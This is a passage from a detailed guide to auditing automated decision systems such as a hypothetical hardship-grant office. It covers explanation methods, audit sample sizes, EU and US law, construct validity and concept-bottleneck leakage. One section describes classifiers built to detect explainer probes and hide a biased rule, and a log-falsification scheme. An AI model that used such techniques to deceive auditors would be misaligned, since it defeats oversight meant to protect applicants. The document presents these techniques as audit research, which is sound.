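An organisation without such records may offer explanations instead. Four common methods for producing them are all based on how a system's output changes with its input.

- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, collects the system's answers and fits a simple weighted sum to them.
- SHAP divides the credit for a result among the inputs by averaging what each one adds when the others are fixed or varied.
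- An anchor is a rule, such as "income above the limit", under which the result stays the same for nearly all similar cases.
- A counterfactual is a similar input that would have led to a different result.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) concludes that, because LIME and SHAP run after the decision is made, someone who challenges one of their explanations is challenging only an approximation of the model. The paper also reports that tiny changes to an input can produce very different explanations even when the decision stays the same.

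An accurate explanation of a decision may not show whether the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that asking for more money would have raised her chances. This shows that the model goes wrong somewhere near her case, but her own rejection might still be correct. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision: equally good models that disagree about the person, false information about the person, and overlooked facts that would change the outcome.

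Intermediate variables make the second kind much easier to find. Suppose the office tells the tenant in case 0417, "You would have received the grant if you had been in rent arrears." She is in arrears, so she knows that the system recorded a false value. The same type of explanation is far less useful when it refers to hundreds of inputs she can't check.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a more general limit. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the system could behave on other cases, beyond what the decision alone reveals. For example, the grant office's three variables allow 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, since each of the eight rows can end in approval or refusal. Learning that "yes, no, no" leads to a refusal leaves 128 rules. The counterfactual about rent arrears fixes a second row and leaves 64,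 so it is informative.

This stops working when the rule can be arbitrarily complex. Günther and colleagues show that counterfactuals are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the rule is some smooth function of its inputs. SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. All three become informative if the recipient also knows that the rule is simple enough in a suitable sense, for example that the tree is shallow. Explanations therefore work best for rules like the grant table, which an auditor could read directly.

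### How much data it takes to check an explanation

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases an auditor would need in order to test explanations by looking for contradictions among them. In the paper's setting, the auditor receives a random set of cases with the decision and the explanation for each, but has no access to the model. Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that supposedly matches the system's behaviour inside that region. LIME and anchors fit this description, but SHAP does not.

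To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If a region contains one in 10,000 applicants, a set of 400 files will probably contain no other case from it. The key quantity is λ, the share of all cases that fall into the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any method the auditor might use, there are a classifier and a set of explanations that defeat it with probability at least one third, unless the number of cases n exceeds roughly

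n ≈ c / (ε · λ¹⁻ᵃᵉ)

where ε is the error the auditor can tolerate, and c and a are constants (the exponent is 1 − aε). For small ε, the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, apart from factors that depend on the required precision, so large regions do make auditing possible.

The regions can be extremely small. In one constructed example with d input variables, any weighted-sum explanation at certain points either disagrees with the system on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases. With 20 variables, that is less than one case in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect similar problems with images, though they think anchors can be auditable for tables with few columns. The lower bound describes the worst case, so some real systems may be easier to check. But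 even an explanation that passes the test could match the system locally and mislead in some other way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

### What honest explanations can contribute

Auditors do better when they can choose their own test cases and trust the answers. Yadav and colleagues studied this case for an auditor checking whether changing one feature, such as an applicant's sex, ever changes the prediction. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the prediction changes in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs to test about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one where it does.

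A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so an auditor can recover the relative weights from a single counterfactual. The nearest input with a different result lies straight across the boundary between the two results, and the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. If the applicant's sex does not change, its weight is zero and it never affects the prediction. This method requires the true nearest counterfactual, but many programs return one found by a search that may not be the nearest.

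Anchors don't help the auditor in the worst case, but typical anchors helped considerably in experiments. On a dataset of US incomes, they let the auditor learn the classifier to the same accuracy with fewer than half as many queries.

The third type of explanation in the study is the path that a case takes through a decision tree. On the deepest tree for predicting credit default, which had 1,030 nodes, an auditor who saw the paths needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the applicant's sex. Random testing took 905. A decision path is a log of the calculation, so this result also supports keeping such logs.

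All of this assumes the company answers truthfully. Yadav and colleagues say an auditor has no way to detect a company that answers every query from a model other than the one it really uses. They suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If the labels are true but the explanations may be false, an auditor can check anchors by sampling, but this takes more queries than random testing without explanations, so an auditor who distrusts the company is better off ignoring the anchors.

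### Explanations that hide a biased rule

The company usually controls both the model and the method that explains it, and researchers have shown how it could abuse this. LIME and common versions of SHAP query a system with artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real cases. In the best-known demonstration, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that could distinguish these inputs from real cases. The classifiers used a sensitive attribute such as race to decide real people's cases but a harmless feature for artificial inputs, so the explanations tended to present the harmless feature as the reason for the decisions.

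The grant office could do the same by deciding real applications by postcode and applying the published table only to artificial ones. Replaying real cases would expose this, because some logged results would contradict the table. The office could still hide the bias by falsifying the variables, for instance by recording "rent arrears: no" for tenants from a district it wants to refuse. The log would then agree with the table, and the auditor would have to compare the variables with the files to find the fraud.

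A company may not need such a trick. Günther and colleagues cite evidence that different explanation methods and settings often give conflicting results, and that developers can exploit this to build models whose explanations always look harmless.

### European law on access to the variables

An auditor working under contract gets whatever access the contract provides. Applicants have to rely on the law, and outside organisations that help them may have to as well.

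In the EU, the most direct way to obtain an intermediate variable is the ordinary right of access to personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A record such as "In rent arrears: no" is a statement about an identifiable person, so the applicant can ask for a copy and have it corrected if it is false. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people already have some legal rights to the kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision.

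Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, summarised in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), have greatly strengthened this right.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The score is an intermediate variable in the lender's pipeline, so under this ruling an intermediate value can legally count as a decision. The same reasoning might apply to a supplier whose software reports to the grant office that an applicant has no arrears, but the ruling concerned only credit scores.

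*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Providing the algorithm or describing every computational step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

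Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, because only its non-binding preamble uses the word "explanation", as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes. After the second ruling, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers the content of the right settled: people must learn enough about how their data led to the result to check and contest it. The record of case 0417 would meet that standard if put into plain language, but a LIME explanation would have trouble doing so because it is an approximation.

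Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers the right to ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review when a credit assessment involves automated processing. The assessment need not be fully automated, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. Hardship grants are not loans, so the grant office's applicants don't have this right.

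### What the AI Act requires and when

The EU's AI Act would probably class the grant system as high-risk, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. It describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but doesn't require them to contain intermediate variables. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and to give them instructions that explain, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

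Neither article applies yet to a system like this one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which also include hiring and credit scoring. It cites delays in technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. Systems already in use before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

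Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, even when a human makes the final decision. The amended timetable, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical reach is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. The exception for older systems also appears to cover Article 86, so an applicant refused in December 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

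### American reasons and New York's rates

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders that refuse an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a lender using a scorecard must name the variables on which the applicant lost points.

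The reasons don't have to include the recorded values. A lender can write "length of employment" without saying that it recorded four months instead of four years. If the decision relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets them dispute errors. Together, the two laws can help an applicant trace the decision to a false value, but only if that value is in the report.

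Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, employers who use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor can calculate this without seeing any intermediate variables. The ratio can show unequal outcomes, but a rejected candidate can't use it to find out whether the tool overlooked five years of experience.

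The city has also struggled to enforce this limited requirement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. The department had received only two complaints in the two years from July 2023. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

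## Checking that each variable measures what its name says

A complete log shows which values the decision stage received, but not whether they are correct. To check that, the auditor needs reference values from people who read the same files and record their findings without relying on the system.

### How reviewers establish the right answer

The auditor starts with a definition that two people can apply separately and get the same answer. The scope statement defines rent arrears as at least one month's rent unpaid on the day of application, but reviewers could still disagree about a tenant who paid half the rent in each of the last two months, or about a file in which the landlord claims a debt and the bank statement shows the payment. The auditor should test the definition on about 30 files from outside the sample and write down a ruling for each hard case. Reviewers also need a third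 answer, "the file does not show it". Otherwise they have to guess, and the auditor will count some of their wrong guesses as errors by the system.

Two reviewers then read each file without seeing the system's values, the grant decision or each other's answers. A reviewer who knows that the system found no arrears may search less hard for the landlord's letter on page 9, and the system will then look more accurate than it is.

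Suppose the two reviewers agree about rent arrears in 188 of 200 files, or 94%. How good that is depends on how common arrears are. If each reviewer answers "yes" for 60 files, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.94 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.86, which is high. But if each reviewer found arrears in only six files, and never in the same one, kappa would be slightly below zero even though they would still agree on 94% of files.

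A third reviewer can settle the 12 disputed files, but the auditor should still report how many there were. The scope statement sets the tolerable error rate at 3% of files, and reviewers who disagree on 6% of files can't reliably measure a rate that low. The auditor then has to make the definition more precise and start again. Replacing a reviewer with a language model wouldn't solve the problem, because judge models also disagree with one another.

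Researchers often work with weaker reference values than these. A single paid worker labelled each image in CUB, the collection of bird photographs that is the standard test for concept bottleneck models. The usual training labels are identical for every bird of a species, and Saralajew and colleagues found that these shared labels match the workers' labels in only about 82% of cases.

### Error rates and their margins

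Halfway through the sample of 400, suppose the reviewers have found 20 wrong arrears values in 200 files. The scope statement allows only 12 in the whole sample, so the variable has already failed. The error rate so far is 10%, but a different 200 files would probably give a somewhat different figure. A Wilson interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. If p is the error rate in the sample and n the number of files, the interval runs between the two values of

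(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For 20 errors in 200 files, it runs from about 7% to 15%.

Suppose that 20 of these files come from a district with a tenth of all applicants, and that four of the 20 have a wrong value. The error rate there is 20%, twice the overall rate, but the confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. The true error rate in this district might be no higher than elsewhere, or it might be about two files in five. If the reviewers had found no errors in the 20 files, the interval would still reach 16%.

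A random sample can therefore be large enough for the office as a whole but far too small for a minority of its applicants. The auditor can solve this by stratifying, which means dividing the list of applications by group and drawing enough files from each. The full sample of 400 will contain about 40 files from the small district, so the auditor could draw another 60 from there at random. If 20 of those 100 files have a wrong value, the interval narrows to between 13% and 29%. The additional files should count only in the comparison between groups. If the auditor pooled all 460, the district would count for more than its share and push up the overall rate.

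The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results. Three variables and ten groups make 30 comparisons, and one or two will probably look alarming by chance.

The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose the reviewers find that 60 of the first 200 applicants are in arrears, and that 17 of the system's 20 errors were recording "no" for an applicant in arrears. The system misses more than a quarter of the tenants who owe rent. If the applicant has a low income and no children, this error leads to a wrongful refusal.

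| Files | Number | Wrong values | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the sample | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| Applicants in arrears | 60 | 17 | 28% | 19% to 41% |
| Applicants not in arrears | 140 | 3 | 2% | 1% to 6% |
| Small district, first half | 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| Small district, with additional files | 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

### True values that measure the wrong thing

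Even if every arrears value were correct, the variable might be a poor guide to hardship. For example, a tenant who skips meals to pay the rent is correctly recorded as "no", and one who withholds the rent because the heating is broken is correctly recorded as "yes".

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply ideas from political science, education and psychology to this problem. They use the term "construct" for an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, using a measurement model that states how the two are connected. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. Its construct validity is how well it captures the construct it is meant to measure, which depends on the context.

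Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, summarises five that are easy to turn into checks on rent arrears as a sign of hardship.

| Part | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Whether the variable covers every relevant side of hardship. It misses unpaid electricity bills and anyone who owns a home. |
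| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with other measurements of hardship, such as a debt adviser's assessment. |
| Discriminant validity | Whether it also picks up something else, such as disputes over repairs. |
| Predictive validity | Whether applicants with a "yes" are more likely to receive an eviction notice in the following months. |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it fits what people already know, for example that arrears rise after someone loses a job. |

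No single number settles the matter, and the office could reasonably keep an imperfect variable because it is easy to verify.

### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known failure of construct validity in an automated system affected American patients with complex illnesses. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give these patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the people who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

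The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to calculate a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. The score was an intermediate variable that everyone involved read as a measure of medical need.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the data behind them, the quantity the software was trained to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They counted each patient's active chronic illnesses and compared Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, the average number of illnesses should have been the same. At the 97th percentile of the score,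 Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict the cost of care. Cost is a convenient stand-in for need because sick people generally cost more and insurers already record every payment. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Healthcare Dive put the gap at $1,801 a year. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active illnesses against 1.2. The shortfall appears only in comparisons of equally sick patients.

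Black patients also had nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 a year against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that equal spending did not mean equal need, since some of the money went on emergencies such as complications of diabetes.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to PBS, they then retrained the algorithm on data about patients' health and reduced the bias by 84%.

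An auditor who compared the scores with actual costs could have passed this software, because it predicted costs reasonably well. The gap appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness. The grant office could make the same mistake if its supplier had trained the reading stage on clerks' past decisions. Checking the system against those decisions would show how well it imitates the clerks, including their failures to notice letters. Reviewers instead have to work out the correct value from the variable's definition and the file.

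### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A variable can be accurate and stand for the right idea but still depend on the wrong evidence. This is easy to study in image classifiers because a concept such as "grey forehead" belongs to a particular part of the picture.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, to check whether variables measured what their names said. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. These were only a few examples, and the paper warned that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottleneck models, so a strange map could reflect a fault in the mapping method instead of the variable.

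A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the concept score falls. Huang, Song and colleagues did this in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). When they erased the bird's head from one photograph, the model's probability for "grey forehead" dropped only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

Huang and colleagues also measured grounding across the whole collection. For each concept, they drew a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the peak of its saliency map and checked whether the correct body part lay inside. Standard concept bottleneck models succeeded between 11.7% and 26.2% of the time, depending on which of eight underlying networks they used. The network that named the species most accurately, at 81.5%, had the lowest grounding score. They then built a model that predicts concepts from separate parts of the image. It scored between 42.4% and 70.5% without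 losing accuracy.

Erasing part of a picture can change a model's prediction simply because the picture looks odd, so a fair test also needs a control. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) masked either the region a concept refers to or, as a control, a region belonging to an unrelated concept. They measured the average change in the concept's predicted probability.

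| Model and images | Concept's own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free model, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Standard model, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The label-free model takes its concept labels from other AI models instead of people. Raman and colleagues covered different parts of the birds in the photographs, and the choice of part made almost no difference. In one case they hid the tail and the prediction for tail colour stayed the same, evidently because the model could infer the colour from the rest of the bird. The choice of what to cover made a clearer difference in the everyday scenes, perhaps because a bowl and a spoon appear separately more often than a bird's head and its tail.

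Passing a masking test is not conclusive either. Raman and colleagues also made simple images of triangles and squares, in which the shape in one position gave no clue about the others. A seven-layer network identified every shape correctly and did well on masking. Hiding the relevant shape changed its score by 0.500, while hiding another changed it by only 0.052. Yet by searching for the most damaging change outside the relevant shape, they could swing the score from one extreme to the other. Such changes rarely occur by accident, so they matter most where someone has a reason to deceive the system.

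Later work found the same weakness in other kinds of images. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the part of the image showing each concept and measured how much of the concept's score remained. Two earlier label-free models kept 87% and 90% on birds, and 81% and 89% on photographs of skin disease. Jeon and colleagues' own model, designed to tie each concept to the right part of the image, kept 79% on birds and 66% on skin disease. That is an improvement, but the scores are still weakly grounded because they keep most of their value after the evidence is removed. The team did not black out an unrelated region for comparison, so even these drops may partly reflect the damage to the image.

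### Why models learn the wrong evidence, and how to prevent it

A model can fit its training labels without distinguishing two features that always appear together. Raman and colleagues point out that if a collection contains cherries but no strawberries, "red fruit" and "round fruit" have identical labels. A similar problem arises when every bird of a species gets the same labels, because the model can then predict every concept, including the colour of a tail hidden behind a branch, just by recognising the species.

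The problem is not inherent in the design. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, found that these models can learn to use the right parts of an image when the labels are accurate and the concepts do not always occur together. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations made concept predictions steadier when other features changed.

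Another approach is to train the model on where each concept appears in the image. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with outlines of the relevant regions as well as concept labels. They also trained it so that removing a concept's own region lowered the concept's score more than removing a control region did. Across six image collections, the saliency peak fell in or near the right region 83% to almost 100% of the time. Without any of the region training, that figure fell by 35 to 81 percentage points, but concept accuracy barely changed, so someone checking only accuracy could hardly have distinguished the two versions.

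Outlines take a lot of work to draw, but the model needed few of them. Adding them to 5% of the training images raised the localisation score by 29 to 65 points. The score is somewhat lenient because it counts peaks that are close to the region but outside it.

### Testing grounding in the grant files

The auditor can apply the same test to documents, since the scope statement provides for a copy of the system that accepts test files. Suppose the auditor takes 50 files in which the reviewers and the system agree that the tenant is in arrears, removes every page that shows the debt, and runs each file again. The value should now be "no". As a control, the auditor restores those pages and removes the same number of unrelated ones, which should leave the original value unchanged.

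If removing the evidence changes the value in 18 files and the control changes it in 2, the system sometimes uses the evidence. But in 32 files it still records arrears when nothing in the file shows any. The auditor can look for the cause by changing one detail at a time, such as the postcode or the landlord's name. The auditor can also add a realistic demand for unpaid rent to the file of a tenant who owes nothing and check that the value becomes "yes".

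Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, recommend declaring the standard, test cases and tolerances in advance, since the verdict holds only relative to them. They also assess how accurately a system interprets its inputs separately from which mechanism produces its success, and they test the mechanism by switching it off. In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid world interpreted individual words accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld. The grant auditor should also test unusual combinations, such as tenants in rich districts who owe rent and tenants in poor ones who don't. If the errors cluster in these cases, the system is probably relying on the district.

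### When conditions change

A variable's evidence matters even when its values are accurate, because an accuracy figure for an ungrounded variable holds only while the usual associations do. Suppose 90% of applicants from a poor district are in arrears, and the reading stage records "yes" for all of them. Reviewers would find an error rate of 10% there, the same as for the whole office. If the city then paid off old rent debts and the share in arrears fell to 40%, the error rate would rise to 60% with no change to the software. A system that read the letters and bank statements would be much more likely to stay accurate.

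If the grounding test fails, the auditor should also state that the findings lapse if the mix of applicants changes noticeably, and the office should have reviewers check a small new sample every month or so.

A variable that fails the test also affects individual applicants, even when conditions are stable. If the system records "no" for nearly everyone in a prosperous district, a tenant there who owes three months' rent can't change the result by sending more letters from the landlord. Only a person who reads the file can correct it.

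## Checking that nothing else reaches the decision

Even if all three grant variables are true and respond to the right evidence, the office could still be deciding by postcode.

The auditor therefore needs to establish that two files with the same recorded variables get the same result, whatever else they contain. In statistical notation:

y ⊥ x | c

If nothing else reaches the decision, the result y is independent of the input x, given the variables c. Two files with the same values of c then get the same result or, if the rule includes a lottery, the same chance of approval. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) treats this independence as the assumption that makes concept bottleneck models explainable and lets people correct them without retraining.

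The same notation describes a different property if y stands for the right answer instead of the system's answer. It then means that the variables are complete, so nothing else in the input would help find the right answer. A pipeline can rely on its variables alone even if they are incomplete, but it will then make mistakes that more information could have prevented. Much of the dispute about leakage comes from this problem.

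### How information gets past the variables

The most direct way for other information to reach the decision is a side channel, which carries information from the input to the decision stage without passing through the intermediate variables. The result then has the form f(c, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is whatever else the stage receives, such as the postcode. Some developers add a side channel on purpose. In a hybrid model, for example, the decision stage uses unnamed units alongside the named concepts.

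A side channel is harder to notice in a concept embedding model. For each concept, this model computes two lists of numbers from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the displayed score p:

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

The decision stage receives v instead of p, the list of concept scores that the user sees. Both lists depend on the image, so two photographs with the same score of 0.97 for "yellow wing" can produce quite different values of v. In the version that Saralajew and colleagues tested on birds, v contains 16 numbers for each of 112 concepts, so the decision stage determines the species from 1,792 numbers while the user sees 112.

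The decimals of a score can also carry hidden information. A hard model rounds each concept's score to yes or no before passing it on, while a soft model passes on the unrounded score. If the grant office stopped rounding, the reading stage could learn to score rent arrears at 0.96 for tenants whom clerks used to approve and 0.93 for those they used to refuse, even though both scores look like a clear "yes".

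*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in a toy task with two yes/no concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if either concept is present. When training put little weight on the concepts, the score for the first concept strongly predicted both the second concept and the right answer. The score's distribution looked more like the answer's than the first concept's.

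Rounding removes the decimals, but a large set of yes/no values can still identify a case. The grant office's three variables have eight combinations, and many applicants share each one. Forty variables would have more than a trillion combinations, so nearly every applicant could have a unique one, and a complicated rule could use it like an identity number. The result would still depend only on the variables, but the auditor would learn very little from that.

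This can happen with the bird photographs, because the shared training labels give each species its own list of 112 values. A network that recognises the species can output that species' list, and the decision stage can then identify the species from the list.

### Why training on a concept is not enough

Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training process, which requires each unit to contain everything needed to predict its concept but doesn't require it to leave anything else out. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

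Training on the final label makes it likely that concept units will carry information beyond their concepts. Any extra information that helps predict the label reduces the total error, as long as the concept predictions stay accurate. For example, a unit could output 2.1 for one bird and 2.9 for another. Both values mean "yellow wing", but the difference can pass information about the beak to the decision stage.

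Rounding both values to "yes" removes the difference. It also discards legitimate information about uncertainty, but the loss of accuracy can be small. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a soft model identified 67.5% of the birds and a hard one 67.3%. On small photographs of a hundred kinds of object, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%.

Almudévar and colleagues call rounding an ad hoc bottleneck and propose a penalty during training instead. The penalty is an approximation of

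I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The expression measures how much unit j reveals about the input beyond its own concept. For a yes/no concept, training pulls the unit towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the target. It also adds random noise to the unit, which makes small differences, such as that between 2.1 and 2.9, much less useful to the decision stage. The developer chooses how heavily the penalty counts, so an auditor still has to test the finished model.

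### Tests with the log and the decision stage

An auditor can use the log alone to group cases with identical recorded variables and look for groups with mixed results. Suppose 150 applicants have a low income, rent arrears and no child, and the office refused 12 of them. The auditor can tell that something unrecorded affected the decisions, even without knowing the rule, because a fixed rule that used only those three answers would give all 150 applicants the same result.

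The cause could be the postcode, a clerk's change that nobody logged, or a new version of the rule. To find out, the auditor can compare the 12 refusals with the 138 approvals. If ten of the 12 refused applicants live in one district, compared with 15 of the 138 approved, the postcode becomes the most likely cause.

If all 150 files have the same result, the auditor can't yet rule out a hidden influence. An influence that changes 1% of such decisions would not appear in any of the 150 files about 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰). The test also needs large groups, so it is little use for a model with 112 concepts. Like a replay of the log, it can't expose false entries.

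An auditor who can rerun the decision stage can test whether it uses information in the scores' decimals. The auditor replaces each score with the system's own rounded answer, so 0.97 becomes 1 and 0.41 becomes 0, and checks whether any result changes. Rounding leaves the recorded answers the same, so any changed result must come from the decimals.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests models that sort pictures of robots into two fictional types. Some of the models used concepts that other AI systems had chosen or labelled. Rounding these models' own concept scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by about as much as replacing the scores with the true values. For a label-free model with machine-labelled concepts, using the true values lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. The models had evidently been using information in the scores beyond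 the yes/no answers.

Rounding the displayed scores doesn't affect a side channel. The auditor can find one by running the decision stage on the same three answers with a different applicant's file attached. If the result changes, the stage is reading the file.

### Tests with scores and reference values

Suppose the supplier shares the displayed scores and the results but won't let anyone rerun the model. The auditor can then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the displayed scores alone. If the system is clearly more accurate than the probe, it probably uses information that the scores don't contain.

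A shortfall in the probe's accuracy might also mean that the probe is too simple. If the probe and the system are equally accurate, they could still disagree about individual cases, so the auditor should also train a probe to predict the system's own results and count the disagreements. Even perfect agreement would show only that the scores determine the result, and the scores themselves could still contain hidden information.

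Reference values allow a check on what the scores ought to contain. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as accuracy that the true concepts cannot support:

Λ = max(ACC_f − ACC_opt, 0)

Here ACC_f is the model's accuracy with its own predicted concepts, and ACC_opt is the best accuracy achievable with the true concepts. In one experiment, models classified pictures of clothes using eight broad concepts such as "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a classifier given the true concepts could identify at most 60% of items correctly. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 91%, a surplus of 31 points. When the researchers let the prediction for each type of clothing depend only on the concepts relevant to it, accuracy fell to 57% and the surplus disappeared.

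A model can leak without having a surplus. If it gains ten points from hidden information and loses fifteen by misreading concepts, Λ is zero. The measure is also useless for the grant office, because the policy defines the right decision in terms of the three variables. Their true values therefore support 100% accuracy, which no system can exceed.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much the displayed score ĉᵢ reveals about the right answer with how much the true value cᵢ* does. Alshami and colleagues compute it as

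CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ*; y)/H(y))

and average it over all concepts. H(y) is the total uncertainty about the right answer. Interconcept leakage is the corresponding excess of information about another concept, and it occurs when

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ*) > I(cᵢ*; cⱼ*)

For example, if each concept in the two-concept toy task is present in half of all cases, independently of the other, the right answer is "yes" in three quarters of cases, so H(y) = 0.81 bits. The true value of the first concept provides 0.31 bits about the answer, or 38% of the total. If the model's score for that concept also reveals the answer, it provides all 0.81 bits, so the leakage score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. That score also provides half a bit about the second concept, while the true value of the first concept provides none.

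Parisini and colleagues found that these scores strongly predict how a model's accuracy changes when people correct its concepts. Alshami and colleagues found that soft models leak more than hard ones, and that some models leak despite high accuracy on both concepts and labels.

A low average leakage score can hide one very leaky concept among a hundred, so the auditor should ask for the individual scores. Even if every score is zero, combinations of concepts may still leak information. A postcode that bypasses the concepts and goes straight to the decision stage would not affect the scores either.

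### Retraining with shuffled labels

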